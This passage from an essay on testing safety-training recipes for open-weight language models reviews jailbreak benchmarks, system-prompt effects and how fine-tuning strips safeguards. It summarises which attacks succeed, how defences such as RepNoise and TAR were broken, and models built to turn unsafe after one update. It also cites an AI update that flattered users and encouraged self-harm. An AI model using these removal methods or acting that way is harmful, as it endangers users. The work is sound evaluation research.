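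Tests with a fixed list of attacks may also be good enough for ranking models. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared an undefended model with three defences, first under fixed attacks and then under an adaptive one. The defences were much weaker against the adaptive attack, but their order stayed the same. This is one study of three defences, all added around a model rather than trained into it. If the pattern also holds for fine-tuning recipes, a fixed list could support the claim that a fine-tuned model resists jailbreaks better than its starting model, but not that it resists them well.

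### Training on requests like the test's

The Mistral figures come from an experiment by Xu and colleagues, who wanted to know whether newer models had simply trained on HarmBench, which came out in early 2024. Newer models do far better on it than older ones. Xu and colleagues built a new set of harmful goals, filtered to minimize overlap with HarmBench's wording and meaning, and fine-tuned two older models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on HarmBench itself. The table gives average success rates over the 13 attacks.

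| Model | HarmBench | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 56% | 62% |
| Qwen, trained on HarmBench | 36% | 28% |
| Mistral, original | 64% | 55% |
| Mistral, trained on HarmBench | 28% | 37% |
| o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, average | 20% | 23% |

On average, training on HarmBench lowered the success rate by 27.9 points on HarmBench and 26.1 points on the new set. The two newer models were still harder to break, so the researchers attribute recent progress mainly to better training methods rather than leaked test data. That conclusion is less certain than they suggest, because exposure to the benchmark closed 28 of the 40 points between the older and newer models, although this doesn't show that the newer models had any such exposure.

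All 13 results for the trained Mistral on HarmBench are identical to those for the trained Qwen on the new set. This looks like a copying error, so at least one of these columns is probably wrong. Only two improvements look reliable, 20 points for Qwen on HarmBench and 18 points for Mistral on the new set. They come from different models, so they can't show how much of a gain on HarmBench carries over to new requests, but the Mistral result suggests that some of it does.

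A group that trains on requests resembling HarmBench's should therefore expect its HarmBench score to improve greatly even if its constitution contributes nothing. Testing on new requests solves only part of the problem, because this experiment used the same 13 attacks throughout. The trained Mistral had become very good at refusing requests in cipher but was almost as vulnerable as before to the strongest search attack. Holding out whole kinds of attack, as well as topics, would better test whether the training taught anything general.

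### The same request, plain and under attack

A model may answer a disguised request because the disguise worked, or because it would have answered anyway. Paired testing separates these cases by giving the model the same request plainly and in disguise. In October 2026, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published the largest recent example, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, both plainly and using 11 known attacks. Each attack was a single message, and none adapted to the model's answers.

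The main result is the resilience gap:

RG = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack

NVR is the non-violating response rate, the share of answers that the judge rates acceptable. A positive gap means the model behaved worse under attack. Across all models, unacceptable answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 points. The table shows four of the hazards.

| Hazard | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, under attack | Gap in points |
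|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The models were best at refusing plain requests about violence and weapons, but jailbreaks lowered their refusal rates most on those topics. Role-play and template attacks succeeded most often, at 35.7%, followed by attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, at 32.8%. Ciphers, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the text each succeeded less than 15% of the time.

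The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the five large models had negative gaps, meaning they behaved better under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't explain why. The models may not have understood the disguised requests, the judge may not have understood disguised answers, or the models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. Putting harmless requests through the same attacks would test the last explanation, because models that had learned this would refuse those too.

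The judge is the largest known source of error. On human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. One person labelled most of these responses, which came from only 15 requests. The error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, since a judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers could hardly flag only 11% or 19% of all answers. The judge's error rates on the benchmark are therefore unknown, and if they differ between plain and disguised requests, the measured gap between the two is wrong by an unknown amount.

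The 11% is not an estimate for harmful requests in general, because the researchers kept only requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely, and among those they favoured the ones most models had handled safely. The 1.56% for violent crimes is three answers out of 192, from 24 requests per hazard and eight models.

The gap between a model's rate of acceptable answers to plain requests and its rate under attack can mislead on its own. Suppose a recipe raises the rate on plain requests from 80% to 95% and leaves the rate under attack at 60%. The gap grows from 20 to 35 points, although the model is safer in ordinary use and no worse under attack. A model that always gives harmful answers has a gap of zero. The recipe's publisher should report both rates, for the starting model and the trained one.

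### Refusals that depend on luck or setting

A model chooses its words partly at random, so one refusal doesn't show that harmful answers are unlikely. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, tried to measure the probability directly. For a request x, it is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers y up to a chosen length:

H(x) = Σ p(y | x), over every harmful y

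There are too many possible answers to add up, so the researchers followed at most the two most likely tokens at each of eight steps, which gives at most 256 openings per request. A judge model then labeled each opening. They did this for four small models and 100 harmful requests, then applied 18 jailbreak templates to the same requests.

| Model | Plain: harmful answers when always choosing the likeliest token | Plain: harmful probability | Templates: requests with at least one harmful answer | Templates: highest harmful probability |
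|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

An ordinary test would have given all four models a perfect score on plain requests, even though Mistral's probability of harmful output was about 100 times Llama's. Mistral still did slightly better than the Qwen models under the jailbreak templates, so a low probability on plain requests does not guarantee resistance to attack.

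Eight tokens are only a few words, and a model that starts a harmful answer can still refuse later. To check their estimates, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template, and had a different judge score them. The rank correlation between estimated and observed harm ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the model, which is good support for using the method on jailbreak prompts. The check didn't include plain requests, however, so Mistral's 0.211 is less certain. Sampling each plain request many times, at the randomness setting users will have, gives a cruder estimate but needs no special software.

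The setting in which a model runs can affect its resistance to jailbreaks even more than chance does. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks against seven open models with no system prompt, then reused the same jailbreaks after giving the models an ordinary system prompt, such as a description of a conscientious or outgoing personality. They used 50 harmful requests, three attacks and five personalities, and switched off randomness in the models' answers.

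For Llama 2 7B, the success rate of one attack rose from 2% to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of another attack fell from 54% to 2% under one of the five personalities. In 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack, at least one personality made the model easier to break than it was with no system prompt. That count probably overstates the problem, because the highest of five results will often exceed a single baseline by a few points by chance, but chance can't explain the 56-point rise for Llama 2 7B.

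Everyday job descriptions had similar effects. With no system prompt, 14% of attacks on Llama 2 13B succeeded. A prompt casting it as a philosophy tutor raised that rate by 50 percentage points, and one casting it as a performance engineer lowered it by 10. No personality was consistently safe or unsafe, so a publisher can't solve the problem by recommending a particular prompt. The decreases are also weaker evidence than the increases, since an attacker who knew about the system prompt could prepare a new jailbreak for it.

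Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request in every setting. The effect appeared only when a jailbreak was combined with a system prompt, so a publisher who tested either one alone would have missed it. Most companies that use the model will write a system prompt.

### Whether a jailbroken model was ever aligned

On one view, if a user can talk a model out of its values, the model never had them. A person who objects to poisoning people won't explain how to do it just because the request is framed as a scene in a play. Park and colleagues lean towards this view when they argue that alignment should preserve safe behaviour in every setting, not just the default one. The earlier finding that some jailbroken models still represent a request as harmful while complying with it also fits this view, because it suggests that the models weren't simply fooled.

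The opposing view is that resistance to attackers is a security property, separate from good conduct towards ordinary users. Maple and colleagues describe baseline safety and jailbreak robustness as "related but separate system properties". People with good values can still be deceived by fraudsters, and a filter that blocks suspicious messages can make a system harder to attack without changing the model's values. Adaptive attackers also broke all 12 of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, so a definition of "aligned" that required surviving such attacks might exclude every model now in use, in which case it would not help anyone choose between recipes.

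The view that jailbreaks are a security problem is more convincing for attacks that hide the request, such as ciphers, or that rely on text no ordinary user would write. It is less convincing for role-play, flattery and argument, where the harmful purpose is plain and the model complies anyway. Those failures count against a claim about the model's values. A publisher can report the two groups separately so that readers can judge for themselves.

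Which tests matter also depends on the recipe's purpose. If a recipe is meant to instil compassion for animals, the model shouldn't promptly drop its concern when a user insists that fish feel nothing, since such disagreement is part of normal conversation. Whether a string of gibberish can make it recommend battery farming matters little. Deliberate attacks matter more for a recipe meant to stop a model from explaining how to make weapons, because the people it has to stop are the ones most likely to rephrase a request after a refusal.

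### What a small group can test

Many attacks take little compute. Xu and colleagues timed them on Llama 3 8B. A simple template attack took about 15 seconds per request, one in which a second model keeps rewriting the request took just under two minutes, and the probability-guided search took about 11 minutes. At those speeds, testing both the starting model and the trained one on 100 requests takes about six hours with the rewriting attack and about a day and a half with the search. A group that has the resources to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model can usually run these tests too.

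For a recipe that claims to make a model safer, it is reasonable to expect the following:

- A test with room for improvement. *A Layered Input-Output Defense* dropped two popular sets of requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, because undefended models already complied with only 0.7% and 2.2% of them.
- About 100 requests, plain and under three or four different kinds of attack, put to both models. At least one kind should be absent from the training data. With 100 requests, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way.
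- Several answers to each request, with the success rate per answer and per request.
- Two or three ordinary system prompts as well as none.
- Harmless requests in the same disguises, to catch a model that has learned to reject anything unusual.

For attacks that unfold over a conversation, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends also reporting the maximum number of turns, whether the conversation starts over after each trial, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task.

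The group should also make at least one adaptive attempt, preparing the attack against the trained model instead of reusing prompts that worked on the old one. Nasr and colleagues advise academic researchers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, because they know best where it might be weak. In the cases where Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with automated search, the humans as a group succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69% of the time. They also advise making the model easy for outsiders to attack by releasing the code and a simple way to chat with it.

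A small group can't be expected to match a competition with 500 participants, but it can say where its testing stopped. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does this well by reporting only figures from an attacker who knew the defence and naming the one defence the researchers couldn't test this way within their budget. If nobody managed to break a recipe, its publisher can likewise report who tried, what they knew about the training and how many hours they spent.

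## Survival under further fine-tuning

People download open models to change them. A clinic might train one on its appointment letters, or a game studio on its scripts. If a recipe's publisher tests only the released weights, the results describe a model that many users will never run. The difference can be large. The animal compassion recipe lost its advantage after unrelated instruction training.

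*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open weights also make mistakes harder to correct. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

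### Accidents and deliberate removal

A user can weaken a model's safeguards by accident while training it for a harmless purpose, or can deliberately try to remove them. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats accidents as a problem of average-case safety and deliberate removal as one of worst-case security.

There is a good case that a model only has to stay aligned under benign fine-tuning to count as aligned. A publisher who calls a model aligned is describing that model, and someone who trains it to be cruel has made a different one. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a stricter definition would leave no open model aligned. It is also unclear whether unchangeable values would be desirable, because later developers need to be able to train away any mistakes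 in a model's constitution.

One argument for the stricter definition is that some harms need only one determined person. The people a weapons safeguard is meant to stop have the strongest reason to retrain the model, and Qi and colleagues argue that a safeguard that doesn't stop them doesn't prevent the harm. If a hundred examples can deliberately erase a trait, that may also suggest the recipe never changed the model much, but the inference is shaky because a few examples can also teach a model a new format without showing that the old one was superficial.

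The kind of further fine-tuning a recipe should survive therefore depends on its purpose. If a recipe teaches a model kindness to animals, the kindness should survive fine-tuning on a clinic's appointment letters, but it matters little that someone could deliberately train it out. A recipe meant to keep weapons knowledge from criminals has to be tested against people trying to recover that knowledge. Even then, the claim that it resists them can be limited to specified attacks. Qi and colleagues compare this to safe ratings, where a TL-15 label means that a safe withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

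### Two defences re-tested

Claims that a defence can withstand deliberate removal have a poor record. Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, according to Casper and colleagues, while the best result that independent testers have confirmed is around several hundred training steps. Part of this gap may come from the difference in units, since each step usually processes a batch of examples, so 300 steps with 32 examples each would cover 9,600. But units don't explain the gap for at least one defence, TAR, which failed in runs of 1,000 steps although its developers claimed resistance to as many as 5,000.

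Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, using the models the developers had released. RepNoise trains Llama 2 7B Chat so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

TAR starts from Llama 3 8B Instruct and is meant to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It first scrambles the model's representations of that material, then trains the model to resist simulated attempts to restore the knowledge. The result is tested on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

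Both teams had claimed resistance only to fine-tuning, and the re-test kept to that.

| Change to the original test | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs with different random seeds | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model | The best run passed 60% in all three attacks tried |
| A widely used training program | As vulnerable as the undefended model | Knowledge returned more consistently |
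| A gentler learning-rate schedule | Not reported | Knowledge largely returned every time |
| Chat formatting around each question, with no retraining | Not reported | The first version rose from about 25% to over 45% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data only | 100 examples largely restored harmful answers | Knowledge largely returned |

The original RepNoise code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so repeating the attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples. For TAR, the developers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. The developers of both defences had not seen how much their results varied, but nothing suggests that they misreported them, since all the original figures lay within the range of the new runs. The defender's worst run is the relevant one because an attacker can run the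 same attack five times and keep the best model.

The schedule experiment helps explain why TAR seemed to work. In the attacks that failed, the first few updates were so large that they probably damaged the whole model. A schedule that began with smaller updates avoided this, and the model regained the knowledge. TAR may therefore have relied on making retraining unstable, and an attacker who knows this can correct it.

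Averaging hid another weakness. TAR's developers tested 28 attacks and reported the mean, but 20 of the biosecurity attacks were variations on fine-tuning with one dataset. Only two used LoRA, and both largely broke the defence. The developers reported this but gave it little emphasis.

The chat-formatting result is more about the test than the defence. The usual scoring compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the model's first token. With chat formatting, the first version of TAR answered in free text, so GPT-4o or a human reader had to identify its choice. These answers showed that the model still had much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. TAR's second version did not have this problem, but it was too cautious about harmless biology questions.

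The experiments with harmless data are the most relevant to ordinary users. Qi and colleagues argue that if training had removed some information, later training on data without that information could not bring it back. This is convincing for RepNoise, since 100 harmless examples can hardly teach a model how to answer a wide range of harmful questions. For TAR, the harmless data were biology texts, which the model was still meant to understand after the defence was applied. Some of the recovery could come from better general knowledge of biology, which helps with multiple-choice questions, but this probably doesn't explain a return to nearly the original score.

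Two defences are a small sample, and Qi and colleagues say that both may still make attacks harder. They advise developers to narrow their claims by naming the modifications that a safeguard is meant to survive. Developers should then test it with attacks designed for it and report the worst result as well as the average. They should also repeat runs with different seeds, use several measures of harm, check whether the model has become less useful, and be wary of saying that it has "unlearned" something. A defence that protects only against accidents is still progress, provided its developers state that limit.

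### A search for the worst settings

Re-testing by hand can't cover every defence, so Hossain and colleagues automated the process in TamperBench. They tested 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with published defences. They tampered with each model in nine ways: two fine-tuned it on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one altered its internal activations while it was running.

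For each pairing of model and method, a program tried 40 combinations of settings. The researchers kept the one with the highest harmfulness score on StrongREJECT's scale of 0 to 1, as long as the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Preliminary tests of models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar or higher scores.

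Without the limit on lost ability, the search would favour models that comply with every request but have little knowledge left. Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18% when the search maximised only the harmfulness score. Its answers could still sound convincing enough to score highly, but they would give little help to someone trying to misuse the model.

The limit is rather imprecise. For a model that scores 45%, the permitted loss is 4.5 percentage points, which is about the same as the sampling error with the 560 questions used. The limit also applies only to ability lost during tampering. The TAR model had already fallen to 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but few users would accept that much loss of ability.

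Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness. Llama 3 8B Instruct's harmfulness averaged 0.35 after the two benign methods and 0.85 after the malicious ones. The 0.35 probably overstates what a typical user would see and is closer to what an unlucky user would see, because the search picked the most harmful acceptable result from 40 settings even when the data were harmless. A defence called CRL reduced the benign average to 0.26 but did not change the malicious average.

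Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models themselves. Most of the defences hardly changed the average score under malicious attacks, and two destroyed much of the Llama models' ability while leaving the models harmful.

Some defences helped against a weaker attack, which had at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. When its settings were tuned against this attack, a defence called Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in the base version of Llama 3 8B. A variant of TAR lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Every score was at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack.

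The weaker attack resembles what could happen by accident if a company trained on customer messages without noticing that a few were abusive. A publisher could reasonably offer Booster's result on Qwen3 8B as evidence of durability in that situation. The publisher would have to check each starting model separately, because Booster did so little for Llama.

People can also tamper with a model without fine-tuning it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning were still brittle against methods that need no training.

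### Measuring throughout retraining

Most tests compare a model before and after retraining. If one model keeps its safeguards for 400 steps and another loses them within 50, the two may look identical at step 500. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test models every 100 steps over a 500-step attack. At each point t they multiply safety by capability:

TRS(t) = Safety(t) · Capability(t)

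Safety is the share of WMDP's biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying the two prevents a model from scoring high by being safe but useless. The final score, the tamper resistance integral, is the area under the curve of this product. The published values appear to be scaled so that a perfect model would score 1.

Suppose two models have a capability of 0.6 throughout, and the safety of each falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The integral is 0.37 for the model whose safety falls at step 400 and 0.23 for the one whose safety falls at step 100. A test at the end would give both models 0.18.

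Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini scored highest of the eleven models, at 0.358. TAR scored lowest, at 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. TAR's average safety was very high, at 0.917, but its average capability was 0.144. Models sometimes recovered for a while during the attack, so the result of an ordinary test can depend on when the tester stops.

The ranking is less reliable than the idea behind it. Each test had only 100 questions, and changing the batch size moved the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.022, which is more than the difference between third place and fifth. The comparison of defences breaks the rule about using the same starting model, because the defended models came from Llama 3 and the undefended one was Llama 3.1. The integral also mixes resistance with the starting level, so a model that never learned much biology gets a high safety score even if it has no resistance.

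For a recipe about values, a publisher could replace the biology questions with its own test, put the recipe model and a control through the same later training, and plot both models' results along the way. The gap between the curves would show how much of the recipe's effect remained at each point. In the constitutional midtraining study, for example, the advantage on blackmail remained after fine-tuning on school mathematics, but testing during that fine-tuning would have shown whether the advantage was still shrinking.

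### Drift back towards pretraining

One explanation for this fragility is that a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They argue for it by treating a language model as a program for compressing text.

A good predictor can compress text by giving likely tokens short codes. The ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text better is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text better. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it does best overall by favouring the kinds of text it sees most.

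Ji and colleagues consider a model that is pretrained, aligned on a much smaller dataset, and then fine-tuned on a still smaller one. They prove that as the last dataset grows, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor, where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data, compression of the alignment data changes roughly 1,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

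The proof relies on several simplifications:

- All text consists of two kinds of token, and the datasets do not overlap.
- The model learns the probabilities of responses perfectly up to a certain length, which increases with its size, and ignores everything beyond that.
- In each dataset, a few responses are very common and most are rare, following a Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues consider this their main theoretical limitation.
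- The model compresses all three datasets together, as if it had trained on them at once.

The last of these is the hardest to accept, because real training happens in stages and the most recent data have more influence than their quantity would suggest. Taken literally, the theory would imply that a small alignment dataset hardly affects a model in the first place, yet a few thousand examples can turn a base model into an assistant.

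The experiments are more informative than the proof. In one, Ji and colleagues saved three snapshots of a model during supervised fine-tuning. They trained later snapshots on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier snapshots on the outputs of later ones. Training later snapshots on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, the two directions used different texts, so the earlier snapshots' outputs may have been easier to predict.

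In another experiment, researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour (either safe answers or positive film reviews), then on up to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. Models trained on more good examples started out better, but they got worse faster and ended up worse than models trained on fewer. Starting higher gave them further to fall, but it doesn't explain why they ended up lower. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Because the second round of examples trained the models towards bad behaviour, the experiment can't show that they would revert without such training.

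Fine-tuning on harmless data is a better test of whether alignment survives. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two assistants on different selections of 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They sorted the examples by gradient size, which measures how strongly each example would change the model's weights. The table gives the attack success rates on AdvBench's harmful requests.

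| Examples used | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly classification tasks and factual questions with very short answers, unlike an assistant's usual wordy style. Training on them left the models' predictions closer to those of the base model. That fits the elasticity hypothesis, but large gradients move a model further from its starting point whether or not the hypothesis is true. A more direct check found only a modest tendency for these examples to push the weights back towards their pretrained values. This happened only in the final layer, and in different components in the two models.

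Whatever the explanation, a publisher who tests durability on a single harmless dataset may pick one that weakens the alignment unusually little. The test should include data with short answers as well as ordinary conversations.

### What tests of outputs cannot guarantee

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's outputs can guarantee its behaviour after an update, so a publisher cannot avoid retraining by testing the released model's outputs more thoroughly. The paper defines a model as aligned if it never gives answer y to prompt x for any pair (x, y) on a list O of forbidden pairs. The model is robustly aligned for an update dataset V if this remains true after one training step of any size on V.

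They prove that, for any non-empty O and V and under mild conditions, an aligned model is not necessarily robustly aligned. Even unlimited questioning of the model cannot establish that it is robustly aligned.

Two models can give identical answers and still respond differently to training. Suppose two models each multiply their input by two weights. The first has weights of 1 and 1, and the second has weights of 10 and 0.1, so both return any input unchanged. For an input of 1, one training step towards an output of 0, with a step size of 0.1, reduces each weight by the step size times the error times the other weight. The first model's weights become 0.9 and 0.9, and its output is 0.81. The second model's weights become 9.99 and −0.9, and its output is −8.99.

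The proof does the same with matrices. If a model computes W₂W₁x, then for any invertible matrix A, the weights W₂A and A⁻¹W₁ produce exactly the same outputs. Bakman and colleagues show how to choose A so that one step on V produces any chosen forbidden output. The formal version has these premises:

- There is a network that is robustly aligned, and a simpler network can approximate it as closely as desired.
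- Training updates only the last layer, split into the two matrices, while everything before it stays fixed.
- The output is a single number, and the update is one step on the squared error. The researchers say that the argument extends to other measures of error.
- The model makes at least some errors on V. Otherwise there would be nothing to learn.
- The sum of V's inputs, weighted by the errors, is not at right angles to the input with the forbidden output, and W₁ does not map the two onto the same line.

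According to a second theorem, the number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way may grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

These proofs show that fragile models exist, but not that they are common. To show that language models can be fragile too, Bakman and colleagues trained models to behave well before an update and badly after it. The update was one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The table shows the share of safe answers to AdvBench requests from two versions of Llama 3.2 3B.

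| Data for the single training step | Ordinary model | Deliberately fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The same 32 examples | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other examples from Alpaca | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| Dolly | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| School mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

The ordinary model hardly changed, which is reassuring for an honest publisher. The researchers do not claim that such extreme fragility arises in normal training. RepNoise is a milder, unintended case. Its released model refused harmful questions until someone fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples. The mathematics row shows why testing with one dataset is not enough, because someone who had fine-tuned the fragile model only on mathematics would have considered it durable.

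Despite the theorem, if a model's weights are public, any user can retrain it on the data they plan to use and test the result. That test is better evidence than a publisher's tests on other data.

### Filtering knowledge out of pretraining

The methods so far try to protect a change made late in training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material. They searched the pretraining data for terms connected with biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage. In a less strict version, they used a small classifier in the later stage to keep some harmless documents that would otherwise have been removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

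The filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters and did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining. An attacker had to teach the models the knowledge rather than just recover it. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. Casper and colleagues also note that an attack with thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although finding suitable training data could be harder.

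*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the explanation. Like Bakman and colleagues, it starts from the fact that two models can give the same outputs but respond differently to training. It reports that changing the unfiltered model's weights, while keeping the function they compute the same, reproduces the filtered model's apparent resistance with little effort. If so, slow relearning is not evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and filtering may add little resistance of its own. This criticism does not affect the finding that the filtered models had less knowledge of the subject before any tampering.

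Even if filtering works as O'Brien and colleagues believe, it limits what a model knows rather than what it values. According to Casper and colleagues, existing studies suggest that filtering can produce durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. A model can do most jobs without knowing how to modify a virus, but it has to know what lying and cruelty are to follow an ordinary novel or news story. A small amount of fine-tuning can then change how it behaves. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from their pretraining data, the model chose misaligned actions less often, but after fine-tuning on bad advice it became broadly misaligned like their other models.

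## Whether others can reproduce the result

A test score describes one trained model. A recipe is a procedure, and its publisher claims that other people who follow it will get a similar model. Reproducing a result can mean any of three things:

- Re-running is using the released data and code and getting the same scores.
- Rebuilding is writing new code from the published description, usually generating new data as well, and getting a similar effect.
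- Transfer is getting a similar effect on a different starting model.

Re-running shows that the published scores came from the published files, but not that the scores are right, because a bug or a biased judge will produce the same error again. Rebuilding shows that the description includes everything important, and that the effect doesn't depend on one batch of generated text or one program's bugs. Transfer shows that the effect isn't specific to one starting model. Tran and Dang (2026) point out in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* that a field can be excellent at re-running code and still have no evidence that separately written programs would agree.

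### What a publisher has to release

| Goal | What other people need |
|---|---|
| Re-running | Exact training data and test prompts, code, library versions, settings, seeds, the judge's version and instructions, raw outputs |
| Rebuilding | The constitution, the prompts that generated the data, the generator's name and version, filtering rules, the chat format, the number of examples and training steps |
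| Transfer | All of the above, with scores for every starting model tried, including failures |

Anyone who has the model's raw answers to the test prompts can score them with a different judge without training anything. This is useful because a company that hosts a judge model can change or withdraw it. Others also need the prompts used to generate the data, so that they can produce a second version and test whether the effect depends on the wording of the first. A list of failed runs shows how many attempts the publisher had to choose from.

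Small errors in a paper matter more to someone rebuilding the method from the text than to someone re-running the released code. Maiya and colleagues released their code, data and trained adapters, but their paper gives the learning rate as 5⁻⁵, which is 0.00032. They almost certainly meant 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.00005. Someone working from the paper alone could use a learning rate about six times too high.

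A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. In the LoRA runs that *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes, the seed sets the initial values of one of the added matrices and the order of the training examples. Publishing the seed doesn't guarantee an identical model, because graphics processors can round sums slightly differently each time and the differences build up. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters twice from the same seed and gave both copies the same safety training. Across 3,212 jailbreak prompts, the copies' failure rates correlated at 0.85, compared with about 0.98 for two safety-trained versions of a single pretrained model.

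The training loss may not reveal differences in behaviour between runs of the same recipe. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) reports that retraining a small GPT-2 model on another machine gave a loss within 0.09% of the first. Someone who re-runs a recipe should therefore expect behavioural scores within some range of the published ones, and the publisher has to estimate that range.

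### Error bars for one model

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 60 of 200 prompts before training and to 40 afterwards, so the rate falls from 30% to 20%. If the prompts are a random sample, a rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/200). Treating the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the fall is

√(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.20 × 0.80/200) = √0.00185 = 0.043.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 10-point fall, from 1.6 to 18.4 points, so the recipe might have had almost no effect or might have removed more than half of the harmful answers.

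Treating the samples as independent wastes information, because both models answered the same prompts. Suppose 25 prompts drew a harmful answer only before training and 5 only afterwards. The standard error is then

√(25 + 5 − (25 − 5)²/200) / 200 = 0.026,

and the interval narrows to between 4.8 and 15.2 points. The gain comes from the 170 prompts on which the two models behaved alike. If their answers had been unrelated, about 48 prompts would have improved and 28 worsened, and pairing would have given the same wide interval as before. Pairing needs no extra testing, but outsiders can check it only if the publisher releases results for each prompt.

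Results from very small tests are highly uncertain. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) used ten prompts, and its appendix gives a 95% interval of 24% to 76% for a refusal rate of 50% on a test of that size.

### Error bars for a recipe

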